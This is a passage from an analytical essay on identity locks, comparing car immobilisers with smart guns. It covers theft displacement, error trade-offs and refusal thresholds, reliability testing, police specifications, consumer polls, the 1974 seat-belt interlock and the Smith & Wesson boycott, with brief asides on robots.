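Here β, the estimated effect of an immobiliser on the logarithm of the theft rate, is −0.72. Part of that gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose by 0.26 on the same scale, although this estimate is imprecise. Allowing for this shift leaves a net reduction of 0.46. Van Ours and Vollaard report these results as 72%, 26% and 46%, but reading logarithms directly as percentages exaggerates large falls. Converted exactly, the 72% fall becomes 51% and the 46% fall becomes 37%. The published version of the study, *The engine immobiliser* (2015), gives the net reduction as 40%.

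Preventing one theft meant fitting the device to 34 cars at 50 euros each, or 1,700 euros in all. Van Ours and Vollaard cite estimates that a stolen vehicle costs society 5,000 euros or more. Cars built up to ten years after the change were about as well protected as the first ones, even though thieves eventually learned to reprogram the electronics.

However, the protection was about twice as strong for small, cheap cars as for larger ones, and for executive models the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Dutch police investigators thought the device mainly deterred joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. Professionals could steal the key or haul the car away on a truck.

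Some thieves turn to older cars when newer ones have immobilisers. This effect fades as owners scrap the older cars, but replacing nearly the whole fleet takes about 25 years. Until then, owners of cars without immobilisers face a higher risk of theft because other cars are protected. Kriven and Ziersch (2007), in *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia*, found the same shift to older cars after Australia made immobilisers compulsory in 2001. Dutch thieves do not seem to have switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle thefts were falling too.

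### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

The United States did not require immobilisers, but most manufacturers fitted them anyway. In 2015, immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia vehicle lines, compared with 96% for all other manufacturers combined, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025), an analysis of insurance claims.

Until 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims at close to the national rate of under three a year per 1,000 insured vehicles. Claims then began to climb, and videos on social media taught people how to steal the cars. Among the most vulnerable vehicles, the rate at times exceeded 37 per 1,000. A missing lock may therefore not lead to more thefts until would-be thieves find out about it.

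In February 2023 the two companies began offering a software upgrade. If the driver locks an upgraded car with the key fob, the car will start only with a key in the ignition. In early data, upgraded cars had 53% fewer theft claims and 64% fewer thefts of whole vehicles than cars without the upgrade, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. With data to December 2024, the reductions were 46% and 52%. The analysis adjusted for factors including model, location and the driver's age, but owners who got the upgrade may also have been more careful about where they parked.

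An identity lock stops a thief from using a machine, but the thief may do some harm before discovering the lock. Upgraded Hyundai and Kia cars had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in before finding that the car would not start. The companies supplied a window sticker to warn thieves off.

Thefts of cars without the upgrade also fell, while thefts of older Dutch cars rose. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that news of the upgrade may have put thieves off both brands. That is plausible if thieves could not easily tell which cars had it, whereas a Dutch number plate shows roughly how old a car is. Stealing these cars may also have gone out of fashion.

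### Why the result does not carry over to guns

An identity lock can only prevent misuse by people who don't have permission to use the machine. Car theft is by definition this kind of misuse, so an immobiliser targets every case. Most gun deaths are not, because the shooter had permission to use the gun.

Cars are also easier to lock than guns. A driver whose key fails on the first try loses a few seconds, but the same delay with a gun could be fatal to someone facing an intruder. Drivers already carried a key before immobilisers existed, so they had nothing new to do, while a smart gun adds a ring to wear or a battery to charge. Car owners also want the lock because they lose the car if it is stolen. Gun owners with children have a similar reason to want one, but a stolen gun mostly endangers strangers.

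Kloepfer says Biofire's pistol contains hundreds of dollars' worth of electronics and optics that an ordinary gun lacks, whereas a car immobiliser costs 50 euros. Guns also last much longer than cars, so even if every new gun had a lock, criminals could still get unlocked ones for decades.

### Robots and their owners

A robot is more like a car in these respects. A household robot can usually take a second or two to check who is giving an order, and its owner will want an expensive machine to be useless to a thief. The same check could stop a hijacker from sending it commands over a network. If the Dutch results are a guide, the lock would deter casual thieves more than professionals and push some thieves towards robots without a lock. It would not stop a hijacker who had stolen the owner's password, just as an immobiliser does not stop a thief who has the key.

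An identity lock would not stop an owner from ordering the robot to hurt someone. It could make matters worse, because a robot that obeys only its owner will ignore the victim's order to stop. Designers can avoid this by requiring permission to start the robot but letting anyone halt it, although a thief or vandal could then halt it too.

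## Wrongful refusals, missed misuse and the limits of testing

Even an identity lock aimed at the right people will sometimes refuse its owner or accept a thief. A designer can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. The acceptable rate of each depends on how common misuse is and how much harm each error does.

### The four results of a trigger pull

Greene gives the four possible results of a trigger pull the names that statisticians use for the results of a test.

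| | Firing is wanted | Firing is not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| The gun fires | True positive: a legitimate use goes ahead | False positive: includes every missed misuse |
| The gun does not fire | False negative: includes every wrongful refusal | True negative: includes every correct refusal |

These categories include more than the two errors a use restriction can make. A jam counts as a false negative even though no lock refused anything. A murder by the gun's owner counts as a false positive, although an identity lock was never meant to prevent it. The four totals alone don't show how many of the failures come from the lock.

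The two errors are linked because a fingerprint reader scores how closely a finger matches a stored print, and the designer chooses the score at which the gun unlocks. Raising that threshold keeps out more strangers, but also more owners whose fingers are wet, scarred or badly placed. Plotting one error rate against the other at every threshold gives a detection error trade-off curve, and Greene suggests using such curves to compare similar guns. Changing the threshold only moves a gun along its curve, so to reduce both errors at once, the designer needs a better sensor or more time to take the reading.

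Developers have aimed for very different points on the curve. Greene records the goals of three developers. *“Smart Gun” Technology Update* (Wirsbinski, 2001) reprints the goals that Sandia National Laboratories drew up for police guns in 1996.

| Developer | Highest acceptable rate of refusing the owner | Highest acceptable rate of accepting a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia | 0% | 5% |
| University of Twente | 0.01% | 10% |
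| FN Manufacturing | 0.05% | 5% |
| Safe Gun Technology | 1% | 0.0001% |

Sandia's goal of no wrongful refusals lies at the end of the curve. If some owners' readings look like strangers' readings, only a threshold that accepts everyone can guarantee no wrongful refusals. Twente and FN were willing to accept some strangers to avoid refusing the owner. Safe Gun Technology made the opposite choice, which is odd for a company designing mainly for police.

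### Why most refusals may be wrongful

A gun lock with a very low error rate can still be wrong most of the times it refuses, if misuse is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that people make 1,000,000 attempts to fire locked guns and 10 are misuse. The lock refuses 1 in 10,000 legitimate attempts, a rate five times better than FN's goal, and misses 1% of misuse. It will refuse about 100 legitimate attempts and about 10 attempts at misuse, so roughly 91% of its refusals will be wrongful.

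This happens because misuse is so rare. Legitimate attempts outnumber misuse by about 100,000 to 1, so a tiny error rate on them produces more wrongful refusals than there are attempts at misuse. For half of its refusals to be right, the lock could refuse only about 1 legitimate attempt in 100,000. The same lock's refusals are right much more often where misuse is more common. If 1,000 of the million attempts were misuse, it would correctly refuse 990 of them, and only about 9% of its refusals would be wrongful. Drunk-driver detection has the same problem, since most trips are made by sober drivers.

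The lock may still be a good idea even if a high share of its refusals are wrongful. Most of the 100 wrongful refusals might happen at a shooting range, where the owner can try again, and stopping ten shootings could be worth that inconvenience.

### When a machine should refuse

To compare the two errors, a designer needs to know how likely misuse is and how much harm each choice would do. Let p be the probability that an attempt is misuse, given everything the machine has measured. Let H be the harm that a refusal would prevent if the attempt is misuse, and C the harm that it would cause if the attempt is legitimate. Permitting the attempt has an expected harm of p × H, and refusing it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × C. The machine should therefore refuse when

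p × H > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + H). H covers only the harm that the refusal actually prevents. If half of the people whom a gun refuses find another weapon, H is half as large.

In the example above, a failed match raises the chance of misuse from 1 in 100,000 to about 9%, because about 10 of the 110 refusals are right. If the person holding the gun may be facing an armed intruder, either a wrongful refusal or a missed misuse could lead to a death. If the two harms are equally bad, the gun should refuse only when misuse is more likely than not, so at 9% it should fire despite the failed match.

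But a gun can't detect whether its owner is in an emergency or at target practice, so its designer has to use the average harm of a wrongful refusal. If each misuse the lock prevents would have killed one person, the lock saves lives overall as long as fewer than about one in ten of its wrongful refusals leads to a death. That limit looks easy to meet if wrongful refusals are spread evenly over all the times an owner picks up the gun. They may instead cluster in emergencies, when hands are sweaty or bloody and people may move too fast for the lock, as some did with FN's prototype.

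People can also apply the rule correctly and still disagree, because they value the harms differently. A gun owner may care more about a family member's life than a stranger's, while a public-health official counts them equally. The owner will want a gun that refuses less often.

The choice is easier for a warehouse robot. Suppose wrongly refusing to move a shelf costs $20 while a supervisor checks the order, and obeying a harmful order to move it causes an injury costing $200,000. The robot should then refuse whenever the chance of misuse is above about 1 in 10,000. A 9% chance, which was too low to justify locking a gun in an emergency, is 900 times that threshold. The robot can also ask a person and wait, which a gun can't usefully do in a fight. The answer changes if stopping is itself dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a heavy load above somebody.

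### The lock and the gun must both work

A locked gun fires only if the lock opens and the rest of the gun works. Engineers call this a series system. If the two parts fail independently, the reliability of the whole is the lock's reliability multiplied by the gun's. If each fails once in 2,000 uses, the two together fail almost once in 1,000. A series system is less reliable than its least reliable component, because each of the other components adds its own chance of failure. Hayes (2016), in *Smart Gun Technology*, is too optimistic in writing that something with several components is only as reliable as the least reliable of them.

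Kodiak Industries, a Utah company that fitted a fingerprint lock to a .45 calibre pistol, reported an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the lock, which it said was lower than the pistol's own. Even if both claims are true, the lock makes the gun less reliable. If the pistol alone fails 10 times in 10,000 shots, the lock raises that to about 11. Sandia required that a lock not "significantly" reduce reliability, and people could reasonably disagree about whether one extra failure in 10,000 is significant.

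Adding a second way to unlock a gun reduces wrongful refusals. Hayes describes the Gun Guardian, a spring-loaded shield that covers the trigger and retracts for either a fingerprint or a code. If each method wrongly refuses the owner once in 100 tries, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. But a stranger can also try both methods, so the chance of missed misuse is roughly the sum of the chances for each method.

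### What a clean test proves

A gun that passes a test without a failure may still have a worrying failure rate. If a gun fails with probability q on each shot, the chance that it fires n independent shots without failing is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A gun with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test, so statisticians treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

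The US Army fires at least 6,000 rounds to measure a handgun's reliability. If 6,000 rounds produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. Kodiak would have needed 30,000 failure-free trials to support its figure of 1 in 10,000. FN ran 150 recognition checks without a failure, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 50. FN would have needed 6,000 failure-free checks to show it had met its goal.

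Counting rounds also overstates how thoroughly a lock has been tested. Biofire's pistol doesn't identify its user again before each shot. Suppose a tester fires 6,000 rounds from such a gun, 15 at a time, and lets go only to reload. The recognition system has then been tested only 400 times, so its failure rate could be as high as 1 in 133. Similarly, iGun operated the switch on its shotgun 13,000 times without trouble. That is good evidence about the switch and the battery, but not about how well the gun detects the ring during a hurried grab.

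The trials also have to resemble real use. Hayes points out that a gun kept for home protection may lie untouched for years before anyone needs it. Firing thousands of rounds in a week won't show whether the battery and electrical contacts still work after years of disuse. Greene suggests testing people under stress as well as at a quiet range, and doing the same with ordinary guns, to separate the lock's failures from the shooter's mistakes.

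### What police asked for

Reliability was by far the biggest worry in the police survey behind Sandia National Laboratories' *Smart Gun Technology project. Final report* (1996). Sandia received more than 300 completed forms from people with a range of experience and jobs in law enforcement. Besides rating their agreement with statements, respondents were asked to write down their two main concerns about a smart gun and two ways it could cause them problems. Sandia sorted the written answers into categories and found almost three times as many about reliability as about anything else. Greene notes that respondents had almost nothing to assess, so they weren't criticising an actual product.

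Sandia turned the answers into engineering requirements. It wanted the lock to recognise a user in under a quarter of a second and to work through leather gloves. Once the lock had identified the user, it should enable or disable the gun correctly 99.9% of the time. The gun also had to keep working if the lock broke down.

Twenty years later, a federal working group set out its own requirements in the National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016). Its members came from agencies including the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. They took most of the requirements from recent government pistol purchases and thought existing pistols could meet them, except for those on the lock.

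Those requirements allow few wrongful refusals. An officer must be able to fire with either hand, with or without gloves and with the pistol in any orientation. The lock must not make drawing and firing the pistol any slower. It must not make a sound or give off a visible signal, though it must discreetly show the officer when the pistol is ready to fire. If the lock malfunctions, the pistol must default to being able to fire. If interference could block the lock, the pistol must detect any attempt to block it and let the operator fire. The institute also recommended that an officer be able to reset or disengage a faulty lock quickly.

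The whole pistol, including any ring or wristband, may fail no more than once in 2,000 rounds. This is stricter than Sandia's 99.9%, which would allow the lock alone to fail once in 1,000 uses. Testers fire 10,000 rounds from each of six pistols, and the group may fail up to 30 times in those 60,000 rounds. For 1,000 of the rounds from each pistol, the tester draws from a holster and fires once. If the pistols recognise the user in all 6,000 draws, testers can put an upper bound of 1 in 2,000 on the rate of recognition failures.

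The tests in harsh conditions are much weaker. Testers fire 15 rounds from each of three pistols after exposing them to heat, and repeat this for cold, sand and dust, and immersion in salt water. Even if all 45 rounds in a condition fire without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 15. The specifications also don't test whether the lock stops an unauthorized person from firing the pistol, and they set no limit on how often it may fail to do so. A pistol whose lock did nothing could pass every firing test, although it would violate the written requirement to have a working lock.

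The institute's *Draft Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016), published four months earlier, allowed no lock failures in 2,000 draws and 10,000 rounds per pistol, but the final version dropped this rule. Even a zero-failure rule can't guarantee a perfect lock, because one that fails once in 10,000 draws would have about an 82% chance of getting through 2,000 draws without a failure.

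### Fail-open and fail-closed

A gun's lock can fail open, so the gun fires for anyone, or fail closed, so it fires for no one. Which happens often depends on whether locking or unlocking the gun takes power. If a motor has to pull a block out of the way before the gun can fire, a flat battery leaves the gun locked. If the electronics have to act to disable the trigger, as in FN's pistol, a flat battery leaves it unlocked.

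The decision rule helps explain why police want guns that fail open. Most breakdowns will happen by chance while the gun is with its officer, so a breakdown is weak evidence of misuse. This stops being true once thieves learn that breaking the lock frees the gun. Sandia wanted the lock to hold out for more than a minute against someone who had taken the gun from an officer. The lock would therefore have to open when it fails by accident, but not when somebody smashes it. The 2016 rule on interference creates the same problem, since a thief could carry a jammer.

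Failing open is riskier for a pistol in a bedside drawer, where a child may be the next person to pick it up. A flat battery could turn the pistol into an ordinary loaded gun without the parents noticing. In its fact sheet *“Authorized User Recognition” (a.k.a. “Smart Gun”) Technology*, the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the US gun industry's trade association, fears that owners will leave loaded guns within reach because they trust a lock that can fail. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board has a similar concern about Biofire's marketing, which presents its pistol as something an owner can keep in the open in a living room. A fail-closed pistol avoids this danger but could leave its owner defenceless during a break-in.

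Failing open also doesn't help an owner whom a working sensor fails to recognise, because the gun can fail open only if its battery dies or it detects a fault. A smudged print from the owner and a clean print from a stranger can both be poor matches, and neither involves a fault in the gun.

Hayes writes that a smart gun must operate the moment someone needs it and at no other time. Nuclear weapons designers face the same two demands, which they call "always/never". A weapon must always work when someone with the authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. No design can fully satisfy both, because every part added to prevent unauthorised use can also fail and block authorised use. Trained crews maintain the locks on nuclear weapons, and a commander has other weapons if one fails, but a homeowner may have only one pistol that nobody has checked for a year.

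### The demand for 100 percent

Some police officers and gun owners say that a smart gun has to work every time. According to NSSF (2019), Sheriff John Urquhart of King County, Washington, told a 2015 symposium that the technology was not ready for his officers, and spoke of it working "110 percent" of the time. *Smart Cops Saying 'No'*, a 2000 article on the website of gun-rights advocate Dave Kopel, says police won't accept a gun that is 99% reliable.

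There is a good argument behind the demand for 100% reliability, even though no gun has ever met that standard, because a refusal can be worse than a jam. Many jams happen while the gun is ejecting one cartridge case and loading the next round, so the owner has already fired at least once. Shooters can also practise clearing jams, and FN's testers classed failures that a user could clear within ten seconds as the mildest kind. A lock can block the first shot, and the owner may not know whether to shift a finger, wait or look for the ring. An owner who lives alone takes on this risk mostly for the benefit of other people, and can avoid it by buying an ordinary pistol.

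The usual reply is that ordinary guns fail too. A pistol that is 99% reliable can pass California's firing test, and the 2016 police specifications allow one failure in 2,000 rounds. Since buyers already accept some risk of failure, a lock should be judged by whether it prevents more harm than it adds.

A rough calculation shows how much the case for locks on police guns depends on their failure rate. Sandia found that attackers killed 182 officers with police guns between 1979 and 1992, or 13 a year. Suppose a lock would have prevented all of these deaths, but an officer dies whenever the lock fails in a life-or-death situation. If the lock fails once in 2,000 uses, it saves lives overall unless officers face more than 26,000 such situations a year. If it fails once in 100 uses, that threshold falls to 1,300. In 2013, one officer was killed with his or her own gun. At that rate, the threshold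 is only 2,000 even for the more reliable lock. The case for locks is therefore weaker than it was when Sandia began its work, unless the locks are extremely reliable.

### The missing reliability data

No one has published independent measurements that would settle how reliable smart guns are. Greene wrote in 2013 that nobody had released data demonstrating a smart gun's overall reliability.

The National Institute of Justice tried to fill this gap with its *Gun Safety Technology Challenge*, which accepted entries until January 2016. It planned to have an Army test centre compare smart guns with similar guns that had no lock. After reviewing each maker's documents, the centre would fire about 500 rounds from one gun in a basic reliability test. Designs that did well would move on to a harder test of six guns, with about 5,000 rounds fired from each, plus 1,500 in heat and 1,500 in cold.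 The centre would also look for ways to defeat the locks.

At the harder stage, six guns would fire a total of 30,000 rounds before the heat and cold tests. If an ordinary gun fails once in 2,000 rounds and the lock doubles that rate, testers would expect about 15 failures from six ordinary guns and 30 from six smart guns. They would probably notice a difference that large, but could easily miss a smaller one. The institute closed the challenge without choosing a winner or carrying out either stage of firing tests.

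Police trials also haven't shown how often the Sentry pistol refused an officer. Sheriff Nathan Johnson of Real County, Texas, whose office was one of six that tried it, called guns of this kind "a paradigm shift" in the maker's announcement, Police1 reports. Buyers can't learn a refusal rate from an endorsement. In July 2026 the Maryland board concluded that no smart gun had yet proved broadly reliable.

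## Why users resist machines that can refuse

Many gun owners would object to smart guns even if somebody proved that the locks worked. They fear the gun will fail when they need it, but they also object that it costs more, takes control away from them, might report on them or let somebody else switch it off, and encourages legislators to make smart guns compulsory. People on both sides treat these objections as one, although each needs a different answer.

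### Failure and cost

Better engineering can reduce the risk of failure, and independent tests under stress could measure the reduction. Even good results might not persuade buyers, because one vivid failure is easier to remember than thousands of uneventful trials. In KUNC's *First commercially available 'smart guns' are available for sale in the US*, a firearms expert said that one or two cases of a gun failing to recognise somebody in danger could "kill the movement for a long time".

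Some smart guns have failed in their makers' own demonstrations. Before a trade show in 2022, a LodeStar demonstrator announced two rounds but fired only one, then pulled the trigger several more times without result. *Don't Believe the Hype. Smart Gun Tech Still Not Ready for Primetime* (Keane, 2022), an article for the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, describes a video of the demonstration and argues that a phone that doesn't recognise its owner is an inconvenience, whereas a gun that doesn't could get its owner killed.

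Cost is a simpler objection. LodeStar planned to charge $895 for its pistol when the average buyer paid less than $600 for a gun, according to industry figures Keane cites. LodeStar's chief executive replied that the pistol cost only a little more than an ordinary gun plus a biometric safe. That comparison applies only to buyers who would otherwise have bought a safe and are willing to do without one. Cheaper electronics and larger production runs could narrow the gap, but NSSF reports that the gunmaker Ruger told its shareholders that a gun that sells well at one price may not sell at all for $100 more.

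### What gun owners tell pollsters

Survey estimates of demand for smart guns vary widely. In a 2022 Morning Consult poll, 43% of adults were interested in them. Keane disputes that poll, saying that in NSSF's 2019 polling only 5% were inclined to buy one and 70% had concerns about reliability.

Those figures come from a survey by the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, not an NSSF poll, and NSSF itself credited them to that survey in June 2019. NSSF's own poll, by McKeon and Associates, dates from 2013. The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence, describes the Johns Hopkins survey, which Cassandra Crifasi co-authored. An earlier Johns Hopkins survey, led by Julia Wolfson, found much more interest in smart guns (Medical Xpress, *Most Americans support smart guns, survey finds*, 2016), as did a later survey by a polling company (Premise, *Poll Reveals 60% of Gun Owners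 Interested in Purchasing Biometric Smart Guns*, 2023).

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKeon for NSSF, 2013 | US adults | Likelihood of buying a smart gun | 14% very or somewhat likely |
| Wolfson and colleagues, January 2015 | 3,949 adults, about half of them gun owners | Willingness to consider a "childproof" gun when buying a new one | 59% of everyone; about 40% of gun owners |
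| Crifasi and colleagues, 2019 | About 1,500 gun owners | Likelihood of buying a smart gun for $300 extra | 5% very likely; 19% including "somewhat likely" |
| Morning Consult, 2022 | US adults | Interest in using a smart gun | 43% very or somewhat interested; 46% for an ordinary gun |
| Premise, March 2023 | 2,757 adults who owned, had owned, lived with an owner or might own a gun | Interest in buying a gun that unlocks by fingerprint or face | 60% of gun owners |

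Keane compares gun owners who were very likely to buy a smart gun with members of the public who were at least somewhat interested in using one. Including owners who were "somewhat likely" to buy raises the gun owners' figure from 5% to 19%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from price, since people could tell Morning Consult they were interested without committing to spend anything. Crifasi considers the 2019 survey of gun owners more accurate because it asked about price and because existing owners buy most guns.

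*Firearm Enthusiasts Are Warming Up to Smart Guns* (Gizmodo, 2022) suggests falling prices as another explanation for owners' growing interest in smart guns. But LodeStar's smart gun was priced at $895, about $300 more than the average gun, which is the same premium that Crifasi's respondents had rejected.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. NSSF (2016) complained that asking about "childproof" guns all but guarantees a favourable answer, and pointed out that even childproof medicine caps are only child-resistant. That is a fair criticism of the Wolfson survey, but NSSF's own poll was biased the other way, because NSSF told respondents that the gun would depend on a battery and then asked whether it would be reliable. 74% of respondents, and 84% of gun owners, said it would be unreliable.

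Premise surveyed people who had signed up to answer questions on a smartphone app, who may be unusually comfortable with electronics. Three-quarters of them didn't know whether smart guns were on sale, so few of them can have had a particular product in mind.

The fairest comparison is between gun owners in the two Johns Hopkins surveys. About 40% would consider a smart gun in the survey that didn't mention price, and 19% were likely to pay $300 extra for one in the other. The surveys were years apart and worded their questions differently, so price may not explain the whole difference. A survey that randomly assigned owners different prices would isolate the effect of price, though it still wouldn't measure actual purchases.

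Few owners seem to mind smart guns being on the shelf. In the 2019 survey, 79% supported shops selling them alongside ordinary guns.

### Control and the seat-belt interlock

Some people object to a machine overruling its owner even when the machine works perfectly. Americans raised this objection forcefully in 1974, when their new cars would not start until they buckled their seat belts.

At the time, only 11% to 14% of Americans wore seat belts, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. From January 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, let manufacturers choose between protection that worked automatically, such as air bags, and a light and buzzer that ran for at least a minute when someone in front was unbelted. Nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by tying a knot in the belt or buckling it behind them, as the Transportation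 Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts.

NHTSA hoped to defeat these tricks with an ignition interlock, compulsory in new cars from 15 August 1973. The car detected whether each front seat was occupied and started only if each occupant had latched the belt, or pulled it out more than four inches, after sitting down. A warning sounded if anybody unfastened a belt during the journey.

The regulators had hardly tested the idea. They had funded only one study, of rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips with no reminder, about half of trips with buzzers and 56% of trips with the interlock. The difference between buzzers and the interlock was too small to be significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

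On ordinary roads, the interlock at first increased seat belt use much more than the buzzer did. Observers at 138 sites found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. A government survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%. These gains shrank as motorists learned to bypass the device.

In the two surveys, 41% and about 33% of drivers were unbelted in cars with the interlock, which gives some idea of how many evaded it. Not all of them had disconnected it. A driver could buckle up to start the engine, then unbuckle and put up with the warning, or could pull out a length of belt without latching it.

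The interlock also annoyed people who weren't in danger or who meant to wear a belt. A driver had to buckle up even to idle the engine or creep along a driveway. The Transportation Research Board notes that most drivers fasten their belts after starting the engine, sometimes when the car is already moving, so the interlock blocked many people who were about to comply. It also relied on a sensor to detect a passenger, so a bag of shopping on the seat could have kept the car from starting.

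Angry letters reached Congress, and the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 to end the interlock requirement, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*. The change became law on 27 October 1974, 14 months after the interlock became compulsory. The law also took a milder tool away from regulators by stopping NHTSA from requiring buzzers that lasted more than eight seconds. The short reminder that replaced them was almost useless. At Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers wore belts in rental cars with the short reminder, compared with 12.8% in cars with none.

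Americans eventually accepted seat belts. New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them in 1984. Observed use rose from 14% that year to 62% in 1992, when 42 states had such laws. Front-seat use reached 91.3% in 2025. Belts had become more comfortable, and the police fined people who didn't wear them. Drivers could still start their cars unbelted, whether they disliked the law or had a good reason to move the car without a belt on.

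But acceptance of belts doesn't show that drivers would have got used to the interlock. In a 1978 survey, the public preferred automatic protection by two to one over being forced to buckle up, whether by a machine or by fines. Belt laws stayed in force until that dislike faded, but the interlock was dropped while it was still unpopular.

Engineering can make a restriction less irritating, but people may still object to being controlled. In 2000 Ford introduced a seat-belt reminder that waits about a minute before it chimes, then chimes at intervals for up to five minutes if the driver stays unbelted while the car is moving. The reminder doesn't stop anyone from driving. A field trial could show how often a restriction overrules people who had a good reason, and how many of them disable it. But those numbers won't matter to someone who thinks a car should never overrule its driver.

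An identity lock takes less control from the owner than the interlock did, because the owner decides whom to enrol and the lock is meant to stop everyone else. The owner loses control mainly when the lock misidentifies someone or when the owner wants to lend the gun quickly.

### Reporting and remote shut-off

Owners may also worry that someone else could monitor or control the machine. Once a gun contains a computer, its owner can't easily tell whether it records each shot or whether a company or government could lock it remotely.

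Engineers can largely address this concern by leaving out the radio, as Biofire did, because a gun with no connection can't send a report or receive a command to lock. Buyers would still need outside experts to open production guns and confirm that they have no radio. LodeStar's pistol has Bluetooth, so the company would also have to let outsiders examine what the software transmits and which commands it accepts.

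Inspection wouldn't satisfy somebody who fears that a future law will require the connection. That person needs an assurance from legislators rather than from engineers.

### The fear of a mandate

The gun industry says it objects to laws requiring smart guns, not to the guns themselves, and many owners agree. Bearing Arms' *Media claims massive support for "smart guns"* (2022) describes the technology as unready but does not object to a smart gun that is "just another product on the market". It raises the concern that people will push to make smart guns the only guns available.

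That fear has some basis. Joe Biden's presidential campaign proposed working towards a rule that all guns sold in the United States be smart guns, and New Jersey had passed a mandate in 2002. NSSF also worries that if a company makes a smart gun that works, people might sue it, claiming that its other guns are "defectively designed" because they lack the technology.

Better engineering makes this objection stronger, because legislators can more easily justify requiring a lock that works. Makers have therefore tried to distance themselves from mandates. Biofire told the Maryland Handgun Roster Board, unprompted, that it opposed them, and its chief executive said the company would not submit its pistol to New Jersey for review, to avoid triggering that state's law. Only legislators can fully answer the objection, by repealing mandates or binding themselves not to pass them.

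The history of the 2000 boycott of Smith & Wesson suggests that something other than the company's work on smart guns caused it. People often cite the boycott as proof that gun owners will punish a company for such work. Gizmodo, for example, says the old gunmakers faced boycotts the last time they got involved with the technology.

More than two dozen cities were suing gunmakers over the costs of gun violence when Smith & Wesson signed an agreement with the Clinton administration on 17 March 2000. The company promised to spend 2% of its revenue on smart-gun technology and to put it in all newly designed handguns within three years, according to the Treasury Department's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*. It also accepted many rules on gun sales. Its dealers could sell at a gun show only if every seller there ran background checks.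 A customer who bought several guns could take one home but had to wait two weeks for the rest. A commission would watch for violations, and dealers who broke the rules could lose the right to sell the company's guns.

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the country's best-known gun-rights group, attacked the deal three days later in *The Smith & Wesson Sellout* (2000). It listed 14 terms that it said would harm buyers, dealers and manufacturers. Smart guns shared one of these terms with a promise to support laws against the misuse of guns. The NRA complained at greater length about limits on purchases, new duties for dealers, and a plan to record the marks each gun leaves on its cartridge cases, which it called "backdoor national firearms registration".

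Dealers had similar grievances. Handloader's *Smith & Wesson*, a magazine article reprinted by a gun owners' group, says a number of them dropped the brand because they didn't want a large British-owned company telling them how to run their businesses.

The timing also suggests that smart guns were not the main cause of the boycott. The Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group, pointed out in *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* that the company was already working on smart guns before it signed the agreement. It continued developing them with federal money until 2005. The boycott followed the agreement, so the wider deal explains it much better than the research does. Still, the deal would have turned smart guns from a research project into a requirement for the company's new designs, the step gun owners feared.

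The company's sales fell by nearly 40% in a year and its chief executive had left by September, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account critical of the gun industry. In 2001 the British owner sold the company for $15 million, having paid more than $100 million for it in 1987. The lawsuits may also have lowered the price. Nobody enforced the agreement, and the NRA later gave the company an award and praised it as a "valued corporate partner", as PBS's *What Happened When a Major Gun Company Crossed the NRA* reports.

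Other gunmakers may well have concluded that smart guns bring trouble, though they could have concluded only that they shouldn't let the government dictate how dealers sell guns.

### Whether a lock makes people careless

Some critics worry that owners will trust smart guns too much and stop putting them away. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board shares this worry and questions how buyers who leave Biofire's pistol in the open would comply with the state's safe storage rules.

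Whether this makes a household more dangerous depends on how the owner stored guns before. A 2022 survey found that 58.3% of gun owners kept at least one gun unlocked but hidden, and 17.9% kept one unlocked and in plain view, according to Rutgers Health's *Many Firearm Owners in the U.S. Store at Least One Gun Unlocked*. For these owners, even a mediocre lock would be an improvement. But an owner who moves a gun from a good safe to a shelf is relying on the new lock to be as good as the safe.

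Suppose a child tries to use the gun in each of 100 households. If 80 keep the gun in a safe that fails to keep the child out once in 50 times, and the other 20 leave it unlocked, the child would succeed in about 22 households. If all 100 then switch to a smart gun and leave it in the open, they are safer overall as long as its lock fails to stop the child in fewer than about 22% of attempts. But if all 100 had used safes, the child would have succeeded in only two, and the smart gun's lock would have to fail in fewer than 2% of attempts to make them safer.

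The people most likely to buy smart guns seem to be closer to the second case. In the 2019 Johns Hopkins survey, owners who already stored their guns safely were 50% more likely to buy one. So the people who would gain most from the lock are less interested in it, and those who want it could become less careful about storage. Surveying buyers before and after they buy would show whether they change how they store their guns, including any ordinary ones they still own.

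Smart guns might also lead people who would otherwise not own a gun to buy one. LodeStar intended its pistol for first-time buyers. For those households, a smart gun should be compared with no gun, and its lock would not prevent the suicide of a person it recognises.

A better lock on a smart gun makes it less dangerous for owners to trust the lock too much, but it may also encourage them to trust it more. A maker could reduce the problem by telling buyers to keep the gun in a safe anyway, but would then give up one of the gun's main selling points, quick access without a safe.

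### Household robots and cars

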